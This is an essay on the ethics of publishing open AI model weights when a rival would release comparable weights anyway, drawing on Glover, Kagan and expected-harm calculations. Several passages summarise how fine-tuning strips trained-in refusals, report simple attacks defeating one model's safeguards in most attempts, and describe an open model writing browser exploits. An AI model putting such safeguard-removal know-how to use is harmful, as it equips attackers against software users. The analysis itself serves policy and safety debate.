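# Moral responsibility for releasing AI model weights when a rival would have released them anyway

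## Open model weights, misuse, and the rival who would release anyway

An AI company with a capable model can keep it on its own servers and sell access, or it can publish the model's weights, the trained numbers that make the model work, for anyone to download. Publishing the weights helps researchers, small firms and hobbyists a good deal, but it may also help people who want to break into computers or build weapons. A company criticized for equipping such people can answer that a rival has an equally capable model and would have published it anyway, so the same harm would have happened. This is the replacement excuse, the claim that one is not responsible for a harm because someone else would otherwise have caused it. The excuse is much older than AI, and both philosophers and courts have had to decide whether and how far to accept it.

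### What a stranger gets with the weights

Weights are the numerical parameters a model uses to turn inputs into outputs, according to the second *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the field by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Setting these parameters by training costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model, but anyone who downloads the finished weights gets the result without paying for the training.

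(Open weights are less than open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the account of its training data that the standard definition of open source asks for. For misuse this hardly matters, because a person needs only the weights to run a model and change it.)

When someone uses a hosted model, such as an ordinary chatbot, their requests go to the company's servers, where the company can read, filter or refuse them, or close the account. A downloaded copy runs on the user's own machines, and the company sees nothing. The user can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on examples they choose, at a tiny fraction of the original cost.

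Safeguards are easier to remove from open weights than from hosted models. Some safeguards are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs, and a user with a private copy can leave them switched off. Others are in the weights themselves, because the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that enough fine-tuning on enough data will defeat any safeguard of this second kind, so developers can only hope to make removing it onerous. The paper counts thousands of open text models that have already been fine-tuned for this purpose. People also keep finding prompts that get around hosted models' refusals, but the host can fix such a weakness once it learns of it.

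A more durable approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns the skill. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this resisted harmful fine-tuning about ten times as well as defences added after training, though it can also remove some useful abilities. It works better for whole fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours, and nobody yet knows how well it works for something like hacking, where attackers and defenders use largely the same skills.

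How much a stranger can do with the result depends on the model. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, October 2026) describes tests of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released that August. Software makers often publish the code of a security fix before the fix reaches users. Given such fixes for the Firefox browser, the model worked out the underlying flaws and produced working attacks on six recent versions, for about $1,000 of computing each. The tests had no real victims, but anyone with the same download and budget could have run them.

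### Why nobody can take a release back

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and sometimes encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the old version. Casper and colleagues compare this case with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI published later that year and which people were downloading more than three million times a month. If a similar fault had turned up in that model, OpenAI could have issued a corrected version and asked everyone to switch, but it could not have forced them to.

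Websites that host weights can delete their copies, and Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual wrongdoers. It does not stop a determined one, who needs only one surviving copy. Updates have a similar weakness, because people who want to misuse the model have the least reason to install a safer version. And since no requests pass through the developer's servers, the developer has no central record of how the model is used and may learn of misuse from the news.

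Licences do little to prevent misuse of open model weights, because they restrain only people who are unwilling to break them or whom the developer can find and sue. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's open models although Meta's licence forbade military use.

Publishing weights affects a developer's responsibility because nearly everything it can do about misuse has to happen before release. If it hosted the model instead, it could make many small decisions over time and correct the bad ones, rather than making a single large one.

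### How far open models trail closed ones

Whether a rival could supply an equivalent model depends on who else publishes weights and how good their models are. The main open-weight developers at the end of 2026 include Moonshot AI (with its Kimi models), Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, Mistral in France, and Meta, OpenAI and Amazon in the United States. Amazon is the newest of the leading developers and published its Ergo model on December 1.

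*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag by counting back from December 3 to a publicly available closed model with the same score on a composite index. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open model, was 93 days behind, and Ergo was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship models were two to six months behind on the day their weights came out. Closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the true lag behind their best work is probably longer.

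Other measurements fall in roughly the same range. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute, reported that open models had lagged by an average of four months since January on its own index. The lag seems somewhat longer for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranked GLM-5.3 first among open models in October, on par with closed models from six to seven months earlier. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute had estimated a lag of four to seven months.

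But two models with the same average score can differ greatly on the one skill a criminal needs. In the results that Amazon (2026) published with Ergo, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 on one software engineering benchmark, ahead of the closed models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which both scored about 71. On a benchmark of scientific computer work, Kimi scored 35.7 and GPT-6 Astra scored 67.9.

The lag between open and closed models roughly indicates how long the world would wait for an open substitute if every open developer were still catching up with a closed model. A developer's claim that a rival would have published the same thing depends instead on the gap between two open developers, which can be large. By Raschka's measure, the best Chinese and the best American open models were about three months apart.

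### Developer A, rival B and the malicious user M

Suppose developer A has trained a capable model and can publish its weights. Rival B has comparable weights. M, a malicious user, plans to hurt other people and needs such a model to do it, but the hosted models would refuse or report M. M will use whichever weights are available. A publishes, and M downloads A's weights, strips out the safeguards and carries out the plan. When the victims blame A, A replies that B would have released comparable weights anyway.

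A does not want anyone to be hurt. It released the weights for ordinary reasons, perhaps to win customers or help researchers, and it has never heard of M. But it knew, or could easily have worked out, that with so many downloads, some would go to people like M.

The case is most favourable to A when B's release is certain, B's weights are equally dangerous, and B publishes no later than A would have. In such a full-replacement case, holding back changes nothing for M's victims. Real situations usually fail at least one of these conditions. For example, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot said it cut hacking data before releasing the model. If the cut worked, a rival with a more dangerous model cannot cite Kimi as proof that M would have managed just as well without the rival's model, however close the two models are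 on general tests.

Something close to this case has already happened. In April 2026 Anthropic, which does not publish the weights of its leading models, announced a model that could build complete cyberattacks on its own, and gave access only to selected defenders. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Z.ai later published the weights of GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that this model has strong abilities of the same kind, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated attempts. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its account of these safeguards should be treated with some care. The defenders had used the months before an open model more or less caught up in autumn. Their work in those months counts against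 the argument, which someone at Anthropic could have made in April, that restraint was pointless because an open model would catch up by autumn.

Current rules do not prevent this pattern from recurring. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to open. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, adds that commercial and geopolitical competition discourages any single developer from holding back. So A will often be sincere in predicting that B would release anyway, and will sometimes be right.

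### Three questions about A

People who argue about A tend to confuse three questions: whether it was wrong for A to publish, whether A is to blame for the harm M did, and what A now owes the victims or anyone else.

An everyday example shows how the answers can differ. Ruth's brother has been drinking and asks to borrow her car. Ruth can smell the alcohol but gives him the keys, and he hits a cyclist. Lending the car was wrong, Ruth shares the blame for the injuries, and she owes the cyclist something. If he had got home safely, lending the car would have been just as wrong, because Ruth knew as much and took the same risk, but there would be no injury to blame her for. Now suppose he hid his condition well, lied when Ruth asked him about it, and then hit the cyclist. Ruth did nothing wrong, and hardly anyone would blame her. But it was her car, and if she refused to give the cyclist her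 insurance details because she had done nothing wrong, most people would think that wasn't a good enough reason.

The same distinction applies to A. Whether A was wrong to publish depends on what A knew, or should have found out, beforehand, and the question has an answer even if no M ever misuses the model. A can be blamed for M's harm only if the harm occurred and A's release is connected to it in the right way, and philosophers disagree a good deal about what the right way is. The connection may involve many steps. Casper and colleagues note that different people in different countries often modify an open model in several rounds, so M may have used a version that a third party altered and may never have visited A's page. According to Bengio and colleagues, it is unsettled who should answer for harm done with a modified open model.

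After publishing the weights, A can't take them back, which would be the most natural remedy. The lesser remedies still open to A are warning likely targets, helping to fix the weaknesses that M exploited, asking hosts to delete their copies, paying compensation, and handling its next model differently. A might owe some of these even if it was not at fault.

Suppose Ruth had a flatmate who also had a car available and would have lent it just as readily. It is far from obvious that this changes the answers to all three questions about Ruth, or changes them equally.

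### What open weights are good for

A could also defend itself without mentioning B. Publishing the weights has benefits, and if they are large enough, the release may have been justified even though the replacement excuse fails.

Some of the benefits go to people no company would have served. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, which has almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis on their phones without a signal. Hospitals and law firms can run an open model without sending confidential records to another company. Outside researchers can examine the inside of an open model, which they mostly cannot do with a hosted one. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier. Fasano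 and colleagues grant that defenders can use even GLM-5.3's abilities to secure their own systems.

How much these benefits matter depends on the model. A model small enough to run on a farmer's phone is unlikely to be what M wants, and its usefulness is a poor argument for publishing a model that can write cyberattacks. For the most capable models, the case for release rests more on research, defence, and preventing a few actors from controlling a powerful technology.

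This defence is weaker when combined with the replacement excuse. If B was about to publish comparable weights, researchers and farmers would have gained most of the same benefits from B's release. If A excludes the harms that B's release would have caused anyway, A must also exclude the benefits it would have brought. The harms and benefits need not shrink by the same amount, since B's model might have a stricter licence or handle fewer languages. But if A's release adds no harm because B's would have fully replaced it, it may not add much good either.

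## The excuse set out as an argument

When A tells M's victims that B would have published anyway, it leaves most of its reasoning unstated. In full, the reasoning goes like this:

1. If A holds back, B will release comparable weights.
2. The same harm will then follow.
3. So A's release makes no difference to the harm.
4. One is responsible for a harm only if one makes a difference to it.
5. So A is not responsible for the harm.

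Premises 1 and 2 are factual, so someone who knew enough about B's plans and M's abilities could check them without holding any view about ethics. Step 3 follows as long as "the same harm" means one just as large and just as early, because an act makes a difference to a harm if the harm would otherwise have been absent, smaller or later. Premise 4 is the moral premise, and no fact about the AI industry could settle it.

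A can usually name several open-weight developers that might be B. But premise 1 requires that at least one of them is going to publish comparable weights.

Sellers of weapons, including the trafficker Viktor Bout, have long argued that if they didn't sell, someone else would. In 2014 Hong Kong's police used British-made tear gas on pro-democracy protesters. Philip Hammond, then British foreign secretary, called its origin "a rather immaterial point" because the police could have bought the gas from the United States. Christensen calls this the inconsequence argument in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* and distinguishes two versions of it. A seller may claim that the sale in fact made no difference, or that he had good reason to expect it to make none.

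Suppose all the evidence A could find before its release suggested that no rival was close. A published anyway, and B unexpectedly published an equally dangerous model the same afternoon. A's release made no difference, but A had been willing to take what looked like a serious risk with other people's safety. Christensen would call such a release permissible relative to the facts and impermissible relative to the evidence. He also criticizes an official who approves an arms sale to a brutal government without looking at the evidence, even if it would have supported the sale, because anyone arming such a government should presume that the weapons will make a difference until he has checked. Model weights aren't made for hurting people, so the presumption is probably weaker for A, but it still applies to a model that can write cyberattacks.

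"Responsible" in premise 4 could mean that A's release was wrong, that A is to blame for the harm, or that A owes something afterwards. Tiefensee (2019) sets out to reject the version about wrongness in *Why Making No Difference Makes No Moral Difference*, and states it precisely: if an act makes no difference to some effect, that effect gives no moral reason to refrain from the act. One could accept this and still think that A owes M's victims something, much as Ruth owed the cyclist her insurance details even when she had done nothing wrong.

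### Three excuses people mistake for it

Someone who adds a little to a large harm might say, "My contribution is too small to matter." Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, retells Derek Parfit's example of a thousand torturers who each turn a dial up by one notch. The victim can't feel the difference between one notch and the next, but a thousand notches leave him in agony. A's case is different, because its weights gave M everything M was missing. They made no difference only because B's weights would have done the same.

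Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, shows why the two excuses need different answers. If someone says a single vote can't matter, one can answer that it might be the deciding vote, and that a small chance of a large effect is a reason to vote. This answer doesn't work for Bernard Williams's chemist, who can take a job in weapons research or leave it to another scientist. If the other scientist is certain to take the job, refusing it has no chance of stopping the research.

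A could have kept its weights private, so the claim "I could not have done otherwise" is false of A. But A could not have guaranteed that M would fail. Some AI researchers define these two abilities as the same thing. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) starts from the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt stated this principle in order to attack it. The paper interprets "could have done otherwise" as having an action available that is guaranteed to prevent the outcome, whatever anyone else does.

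*Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) applies the same idea to two factories, either of which can kill the fish in a river by dumping its waste. If both dump at once, neither is responsible under the paper's definition, because neither alone could have saved the fish. Taken literally, the definition excuses even more than A's argument does, since it also clears a factory that dumped while the other stayed clean, on the grounds that the other *could* have dumped. The definition may be useful for studying decision procedures, but it's a poor guide to whom to blame.

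The excuse "The user did it, not I" doesn't involve B, and A could give it even if A were the only AI company in the world. On a website where philosophers answer the public's questions, someone cited the argument that dealing in arms is not wrong, only the use people make of them, and asked whether it also covers drug dealing. Segal (2008) thought it a bad argument even for arms, because a dealer has no guarantee against illegitimate killing, and such killing often follows. As stated, this answer is too broad, because a shop that sells kitchen knives has no guarantee either. Whether M's free choice shields A is a question about complicity, separate from the question of replacement, and A could be right about one and wrong about the other.

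### Glover on small differences

The classic discussion of these excuses is the philosopher Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (translated into Polish as Glover, 2003). He begins with a chemical weapons scientist who admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he refuses. Glover notes that if this is a good defence, it is hard to think of an act it wouldn't excuse, since there is always somebody willing to work as a hired killer or run a gas chamber. Most people therefore don't take the defence very seriously, but Glover thinks it is much harder to refute than they suppose, especially for consequentialists like himself, who judge acts by their results.

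He first considers people who say that their act makes only a small difference. Sometimes they are under a size illusion. Saving one life is worth as much in a famine as anywhere else, but someone who could save one person may conclude that giving is pointless because the famine will continue anyway. An AI company would make the same mistake if it dismissed M's victims as negligible compared with all the computer crime in the world.

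In other cases the effect really is tiny, and Glover distinguishes two kinds of threshold for them. An absolute threshold is a sharp boundary between outcomes, as in an election, where an extra vote either changes the winner or doesn't. A discrimination threshold is the point at which people begin to notice a change. If one household leaves a heater on during an electricity shortage, everyone's power cut might last a hundredth of a second longer. Nobody notices, but the effect is real, and enough heaters make the cuts long.

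Glover thinks it is a mistake to treat the heater like the vote, and he illustrates this with a story. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred unarmed people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's meal. The next week the bandits have scruples. Each plate holds a hundred beans, and each bandit takes one bean from every plate. In the original, quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013), they go away "pleased to have done no harm". The villagers are as hungry as the week before, but if a loss too small to notice counts as nothing, no bandit has harmed anyone.

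Glover proposes the principle of divisibility to avoid this result. Where harm comes in degrees, an act whose effect is too small to notice counts as causing a fraction of the harm it contributes to. If a hundred such acts together cause one noticeable harm, each has caused a hundredth of it. A bandit who takes one bean from each of a hundred people therefore does 100 × 1/100 of the harm of stealing one lunch, which is as much harm as before.

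Tiefensee finds the idea of an imperceptible harm implausible, and thinks one should explain why the small contributor has a reason to stop without claiming that he harms anyone. Glover himself does not apply the principle everywhere. If only one household in the country ignores the appeal to save power, the power cut never gets noticeably longer, and he is inclined to say that this household does no harm. So the harm in an act can depend on what other people do.

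The divisibility principle is not much use against A in a full-replacement case. The bandits share out one large harm between them. M, however, needs only one set of weights, so there is an absolute threshold: once one developer has published, a second release adds nothing to what M can do. A is more like a bandit who takes a whole plate while another waits behind him to take the same one. The principle does apply if A's release adds a few misusers to the thousands whom B would have equipped, and in that case A may not treat its contribution as zero.

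### When an act really changes nothing

In the remaining cases, where an act makes nothing worse once everything has been counted, Glover thinks its consequences do not make it wrong, and he finds no other good reason to condemn it. Richard Yetter Chappell agrees in *When Is Inefficacy Objectionable* (2020). If everyone else is certain to cause the harm whatever one does, he sees no point in a gesture of cooperation that nobody will join, and he blames the people determined to do harm.

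But Glover argues that having a replacement doesn't show that the total results would be equal. The scientist could do something useful instead that the other applicant might not have done. Refusing on principle may slightly change what his colleagues think of weapons research, and it lets him campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job intending to work as slowly as he can, his bad faith may spread to the rest of his life, and he may lose the self-respect that decent behaviour depends on.

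Side effects like these can also favour taking the job. Glover imagines an obscure scientist with a large family, little money and hardly any chance of other work, whose refusal nobody would notice. He says the case would be different for someone like Bertrand Russell. A leading AI company is more like Russell. If A refuses publicly and explains why, B's release may look worse to customers and legislators, and A can press without embarrassment for rules on releases.

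Some side effects, which Glover calls spirals, reinforce themselves. People desert a currency because others are deserting it, and a small party that wins a few more votes looks more worth voting for next time. No future voter will notice whether a party got 8,341,692 votes or 8,341,691, but by the principle of divisibility the extra vote still counts for its fraction of whatever follows. People rarely know where a spiral begins or how steep it will be. A release could start one by making the next dangerous release seem normal, and A would miss this harm if it looked only at M.

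Christensen adds an effect that Glover doesn't discuss. People oppressed by a regime may reasonably take a foreign arms sale to it as a sign that the seller thinks little of them, and he counts this insult as a harm beyond the injuries they would have suffered anyway. This argument applies better to arms sales than to open weights. A published its model for everyone and had never heard of M, so M's victims have less reason to feel that A despised them in particular.

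Glover also considers fairness. David Lyons had compared voting with eight people pushing a car uphill when six would be enough. Glover agrees that it is unfair to stop pushing, which makes the work harder for the others, but nobody finds voting harder because someone else stayed at home. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a course handout, objects that he assumes unfairness matters only if it burdens somebody, which believers in fairness deny. This objection would be serious if A's rivals were giving something up by holding back. In a full-replacement case, though, B isn't holding back, and it is hard to say whom A would be treating unfairly.

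### "But not through me"

One way to condemn the scientist without counting consequences is to forbid some acts absolutely. Glover objects that the list of forbidden acts would have to be very long, and that nobody has explained how to decide what goes on it. He is more interested in a milder idea from the Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that an ordinary brave person can refuse to take part in lies: let the lie come into the world, and even rule it, but not through me. Glover turns this into the Solzhenitsyn principle, that it matters morally whether a bad outcome happens through one's own act, as well as whether it happens at all. A developer who followed this principle would refuse to supply M with a model, even though M may well get one elsewhere.

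Glover rejects the principle, and his main example also comes from Williams. A traveller called Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. They will free the other nineteen if Jim shoots one. Glover thinks Jim should do it, and that refusing would put keeping his own hands clean ahead of other people's lives. Williams had argued that someone who treats his horror at the killing as merely an unpleasant feeling loses his moral integrity. Glover answers that people can examine a moral feeling and decide to discount it, as an atheist may discount the guilt he still feels about lying in bed on a Sunday morning.

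The principle also depends on the common belief that it is worse to do harm than to let the same harm happen, which he thinks is hard to defend. And he suspects that people who admire the character of someone like Solzhenitsyn too easily conclude that the decision must have been right. He retells a story from *The Brothers Karamazov* as a warning against being too possessive about one's own virtue. A wicked old woman is in a lake of fire, and her angel starts to pull her out with an onion, because she once gave one to a beggar. When other sinners catch hold of her, she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, and it breaks.

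The charge of selfishness is much weaker against a developer in A's position than against Jim. If Jim refuses, nineteen people die who would otherwise have lived. If A withholds its weights in a full-replacement case, M's victims are no worse off, and researchers and farmers can use B's weights. Most of the loss falls on A, which gives up some customers and prestige. So Glover's best argument against the principle doesn't show that A would be wrong to follow it, or that A has to.

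Victor Tadros's variation on Jim's case, which Christensen discusses, is a better test. The soldier intends to kill one villager unless Jim does it, and if Jim does, he gets some jellybeans that would otherwise go to waste. The villager is no worse off, but Tadros says it is surely wrong for Jim to kill him. It is hard to disagree, and if he is right, premise 4 is false as a claim about wrongness, because an act can be wrong on account of a harm that would have happened anyway.

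This doesn't settle A's case, because Jim would be killing the man in order to get the sweets. Christensen points out that many arms exporters only foresee the harm, and that their plans would succeed just as well if rebels destroyed the weapons on delivery. A is in the same position, and would be delighted if M never downloaded anything. Christensen also sketches the complaint that exporters exploit the victims by treating their vulnerability as a chance for profit. This complaint has some force against someone who sells to a known oppressor, but less against A, whose customers are mostly harmless.

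### If the excuse became popular

Glover's last worry is what would happen if people believed him. Most people reason carelessly and tend to favour themselves, so many who accepted the excuse would use it for acts that did make a difference. He thinks critics overestimate this danger, because people can learn about spirals and fractions. He had seen an anti-litter poster on which every falling scrap of paper was saying that it would make no difference by itself, and people with no interest in philosophy understood it.

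Glover also sees no contradiction in a morality whose followers should keep parts of it quiet. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick had said much the same. Glover therefore ends his list of conclusions by saying that when the excuse is sound, it should sometimes not be publicised.

This is awkward for a company such as A, because its rivals also hear the excuse it offers to its victims, customers and critics. Even if a sound excuse would justify A in private, announcing it may have bad effects, and A has to count those too.

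### "What if everyone did it?"

Many people's first answer to A would be to ask what would happen if every developer did the same. The dispute is partly about which rows of a small table to compare:

| Who publishes | Can M carry out the attack? |
|---|---|
| Nobody | No |
| B alone | Yes |
| A and B | Yes |

A compares the last two rows and finds no difference, while the critic compares the last row with the first and finds a large one. Both comparisons are accurate, so the critic needs to explain why the first row matters when B is going to publish.

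Glover doubts that asking "what if everyone did it?" gives a different answer from asking "what if I do it?", and he relies on an argument that Lyons made in 1965. The answer to the first question depends on how one describes "it". If everyone broke promises, the result would be bad, but if everyone broke promises only when a life was at stake, it might be good. If every biologist worked on chemical weapons, the result would be terrible, but if the only ones who did so were those whose place an equally qualified colleague would otherwise take, their decisions would change nothing. Lyons thought that once the description includes everything that affects the results, the two questions always have the same answer.

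Some philosophers responded by limiting what the description may include about other people. Glover objects that this can lead to disastrous choices, because what other people do is often the most important fact. A country that ignored how its neighbours would react might disarm because it would be good if all countries did, and an enemy might then destroy it.

*Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (Regan, 1980) gives a less violent example of the same problem. Two people, Whiff and Poof, can each push a button. The result is worth 3 if both push, 4 if exactly one does, and 0 if neither does. If each asks what would happen if both did the same, both will push and get 3. But if Poof is pushing anyway, Whiff could get them 4 by doing nothing.

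But Regan also thinks that Lyons's argument fails. Suppose the description of Whiff's situation includes the fact that Poof is pushing. If Whiff pushes too, they are in the same situation, since each faces someone who pushes. If Whiff doesn't push, their situations differ. So the only people who count as being in Whiff's situation are those already doing what Whiff does, and asking what would happen if everyone in that situation did the same amounts to asking what would happen if Whiff alone did it. Regan concludes that Lyons misread the traditional test, which lets Whiff decide who is in the same position before deciding what to do.

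The critic can therefore keep the broad description, "publishing dangerous weights", without making a logical mistake. But the critic still needs a reason to prefer it to A's narrower one, "publishing dangerous weights that a rival is certain to publish anyway".

Ordinary moral thinking offers some support for the broad one. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) studied acts that are harmless if a few people do them but ruinous if many do. In one case, holidaymakers at a lake can buy a new hook that catches far more fish. The lake is fine if fewer than three people use the hook, but the fish die out if more than seven do. In a first study with similar cases, participants accepted "if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad" as a good explanation of why the act was wrong in 77 percent of responses, and accepted that it had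 harmed someone in 20 percent.

The researchers suggest that people are asking what would happen if everyone *felt free* to do it. If they were asking what would happen if everyone did it, becoming a dentist would be wrong, because a society of only dentists would collapse. On this version, we compare the result if everyone who wanted to act did so with the result if none of them did. Since A and B both want to publish, that again means comparing the last row of the table with the first.

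The lake differs importantly from A's case, though, because anyone who uses the hook takes advantage of other holidaymakers who want to use it but hold back, whereas B is not holding back. The experiments also show how people judge, which is weaker evidence about whether they judge correctly. And they don't settle what everyone is supposed to feel free to do. If developers may publish only when a rival is certain to publish something just as dangerous and just as soon, that freedom sounds fairly harmless, but a developer then has to show that its rival really was certain to do so.

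## How much difference one release makes

A developer who uses the replacement excuse can often show that a rival will probably publish comparable weights, but can rarely show that the rival is certain to, or that it will do so on the same day. Because the rival might not publish, or might publish later, the developer's release can still account for a large part of the harm.

### A rival who will probably publish, but later

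Suppose people like M do 10 units of harm a month while weights like A's are openly available. A unit could be a million dollars stolen or one hospital's computers shut down. The harm goes on for 24 months, after which the weights are too old to be of much use. If A publishes today, the total is 240 units.

If A holds back, there is an 80 percent chance that B publishes comparable weights after six months, which leaves 18 months of harm, or 180 units. There is a 20 percent chance that nobody publishes and there is no harm. So the expected harm if A holds back is 0.8 × 180 = 144 units. If A releases, the harm is 240 units. A's release therefore adds 96 units, or 40 percent of the total, even though B will probably publish if A doesn't.

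To vary the numbers, let h be the monthly harm, T the number of months, q the probability that B publishes if A holds back, and d the length of B's delay in months. Publishing leads to hT units of harm and holding back leads to an expected qh(T − d). The difference between them is

h[T(1 − q) + qd].

The first term in the brackets comes from the chance that B never publishes, in which case A's release adds all T months of harm. The second comes from the chance that B publishes late, in which case A's release adds d months. In the example, each term happens to be 4.8 months. A's release adds harm in either case, 60 units if B was going to publish and 240 if B wasn't.

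Neither term can be negative, so A's expected difference is zero only when both terms are zero. The first is zero only when q = 1. The second is then simply d, which is zero only when B publishes no later than A. So B has to be both certain and on time, as in the full-replacement case. (That case also requires B's weights to be equally dangerous, which the formula assumes by using the same h for both models.)

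The table gives the units of harm that A's release adds, out of 240, for several values of q and d.

| Chance that B publishes | No delay | 3 months' delay | 6 months' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 48 | 72 | 96 |
| 95% | 12 | 40.5 | 69 |
| 100% | 0 | 30 | 60 |

A's release still adds an eighth of the harm even if B is certain to publish three months later. The best American open model trails the best Chinese one by about three months.

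A can strengthen its case by naming several rivals. If three rivals each had an independent 80 percent chance of publishing, the chance that none would is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent. But a new law or a shocking attack could stop all three at once, so the chances aren't independent and the real figure would be higher. Even if one rival is certain to publish, A's release still gives people access to the weights for the months before the first rival does.

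The delay matters more when the weights are dangerous only for a short time. If T is 12 months instead of 24, A's share of the harm in the original example rises from 40 to 60 percent. The dangerous period could easily be short for hacking, because a model's skill at attacking today's software becomes less useful as people fix that software.

A could object that M will wait for B to release. The objection is fair if M is patient and has only one plan, because the victims would suffer the same harm six months later. The formula fits people who attack someone every month, since a six-month delay prevents six months of attacks. Even a patient M may lose interest or be arrested before B releases.

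### What the formula leaves out

The probability q is the chance that B publishes *if A holds back*. B may be more likely to publish if A does, because an open release attracts customers and attention, and a competitor may answer with one of its own. Suppose B would publish with 95 percent probability after seeing A do it, but with only 50 percent probability otherwise. The right value of q is then 0.5, and with a six-month delay A's release adds 150 of the 240 units. A could easily miss this, because it will most likely see B publish and conclude that the excuse was sound.

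It is hard for an outsider to tell which kind of case a release is. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks of OpenAI's gpt-oss in 2025. Both companies were probably far into developing their models by then, since a few weeks is very little time to build one from nothing. But OpenAI's release could still have affected their decisions to publish, which can easily be made in a few weeks.

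B's model may also be derived from A's. B can download A's weights and train them further, or it can train its own model on the answers A's model gives, which is called distillation. In 2026 American officials accused several Chinese developers of distilling American models on a large scale. If B could not have built its model without A's weights, B isn't an independent replacement, and A can't use B's release as an excuse. Distillation is less clear-cut, because B can also collect answers from a hosted model. A could try to detect and block this, but keeping the weights private might only slow B down.

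According to the formula, a second open model adds no harm once the first is out. In practice, one model may run on cheaper hardware while another is better at writing Russian, and an attacker who gets stuck with one can try the other. Attackers might also divide a job between models. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the company's rules for its most capable models, allows for testing this. If two open models lead to 11 units of harm a month and one alone leads to 10, then B doesn't fully replace A even if B's release is certain and on time, and A's release adds 24 units over the two years.

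A delay can also give defenders time to prepare, as it did in the months before GLM-5.3 appeared. Suppose they use B's six-month delay to cut the monthly harm from 10 units to 7.5. The expected harm if A holds back then falls from 144 units to 108, so A's release adds 132 units instead of 96.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers judge a release partly by how well society can withstand and recover from the harm, so the same weights could be too dangerous one year and acceptable the next. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, wrote the framework with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3. It reports that Z.ai let selected security partners evaluate that model first and published the weights only after safety evaluations. A developer can therefore create some useful delay without its rivals' help.

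These corrections mostly increase A's share of the harm. But its share could be smaller if B's weights would have been worse, because A's release could then do some good by drawing users away from them.

### Twenty-five chickens in a crate

So far, A has been able to estimate q and d. A developer that can't estimate them may conclude that one release among so many is very unlikely to matter. *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) answers the same reasoning about buying chicken.

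Kagan assumes that a factory-farmed chicken suffers more than its eater enjoys the meal. In his example, a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25, so most purchases change nothing. A customer who has no idea how many others are buying has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order, and the order means suffering for 25 chickens. The expected effect of buying one chicken is 1/25 × 25 = 1 chicken, the same as if the butcher ordered a new bird after every sale. The size of the crate doesn't matter, because a bigger crate makes each purchase less likely to trigger an order but makes the order larger in the same proportion.

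In Kagan's example, a butcher orders another crate of chickens for every 25 sold, and whether a customer makes a difference depends on how many people buy in total, not on who buys the 25th chicken. If exactly 25 people buy one, any of them could have prevented the order by not buying. If 67 do, none of them could have changed the number of crates. Even the 50th customer couldn't have, because the next customer would have triggered the second order instead. A is in the 50th customer's position if B is about to publish the same thing.

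Glover's principle of divisibility divides the harm into shares. Kagan rejects this because he thinks a person's share doesn't measure the difference their act makes. Suppose five people together save 25 lives, though four could have saved all 25. It can't be right to credit each person with five lives, because the fifth would then seem to have a good reason to stay, even when he could go and save somebody else who will otherwise die.

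Kagan also argues that the case of the thousand torturers is impossible as described. If someone asks the victim at every notch whether he is in pain, he will say no at the start and yes at the end. His answer must change somewhere, and at that notch a torturer made a difference the victim could feel. Nefsky replied in the same year that "pain" is vague. A victim on the borderline might say no at one notch and yes at the next although both feel the same to him, so a change in his answer doesn't prove there was a trigger. This dispute matters less for A, whose case has a sharp threshold.

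Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, raises a problem that matters for A. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts each month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month, so the 18,001st sale would trigger 5,000 extra shirts. By Kagan's reasoning, buying one shirt should lead on average to about one more shirt. For that to be true, the chance that sales reach exactly 18,001 would have to be about 1 in 5,000. Given Richard's sales history, the chance is far smaller, so the expected effect of buying a shirt is practically zero.

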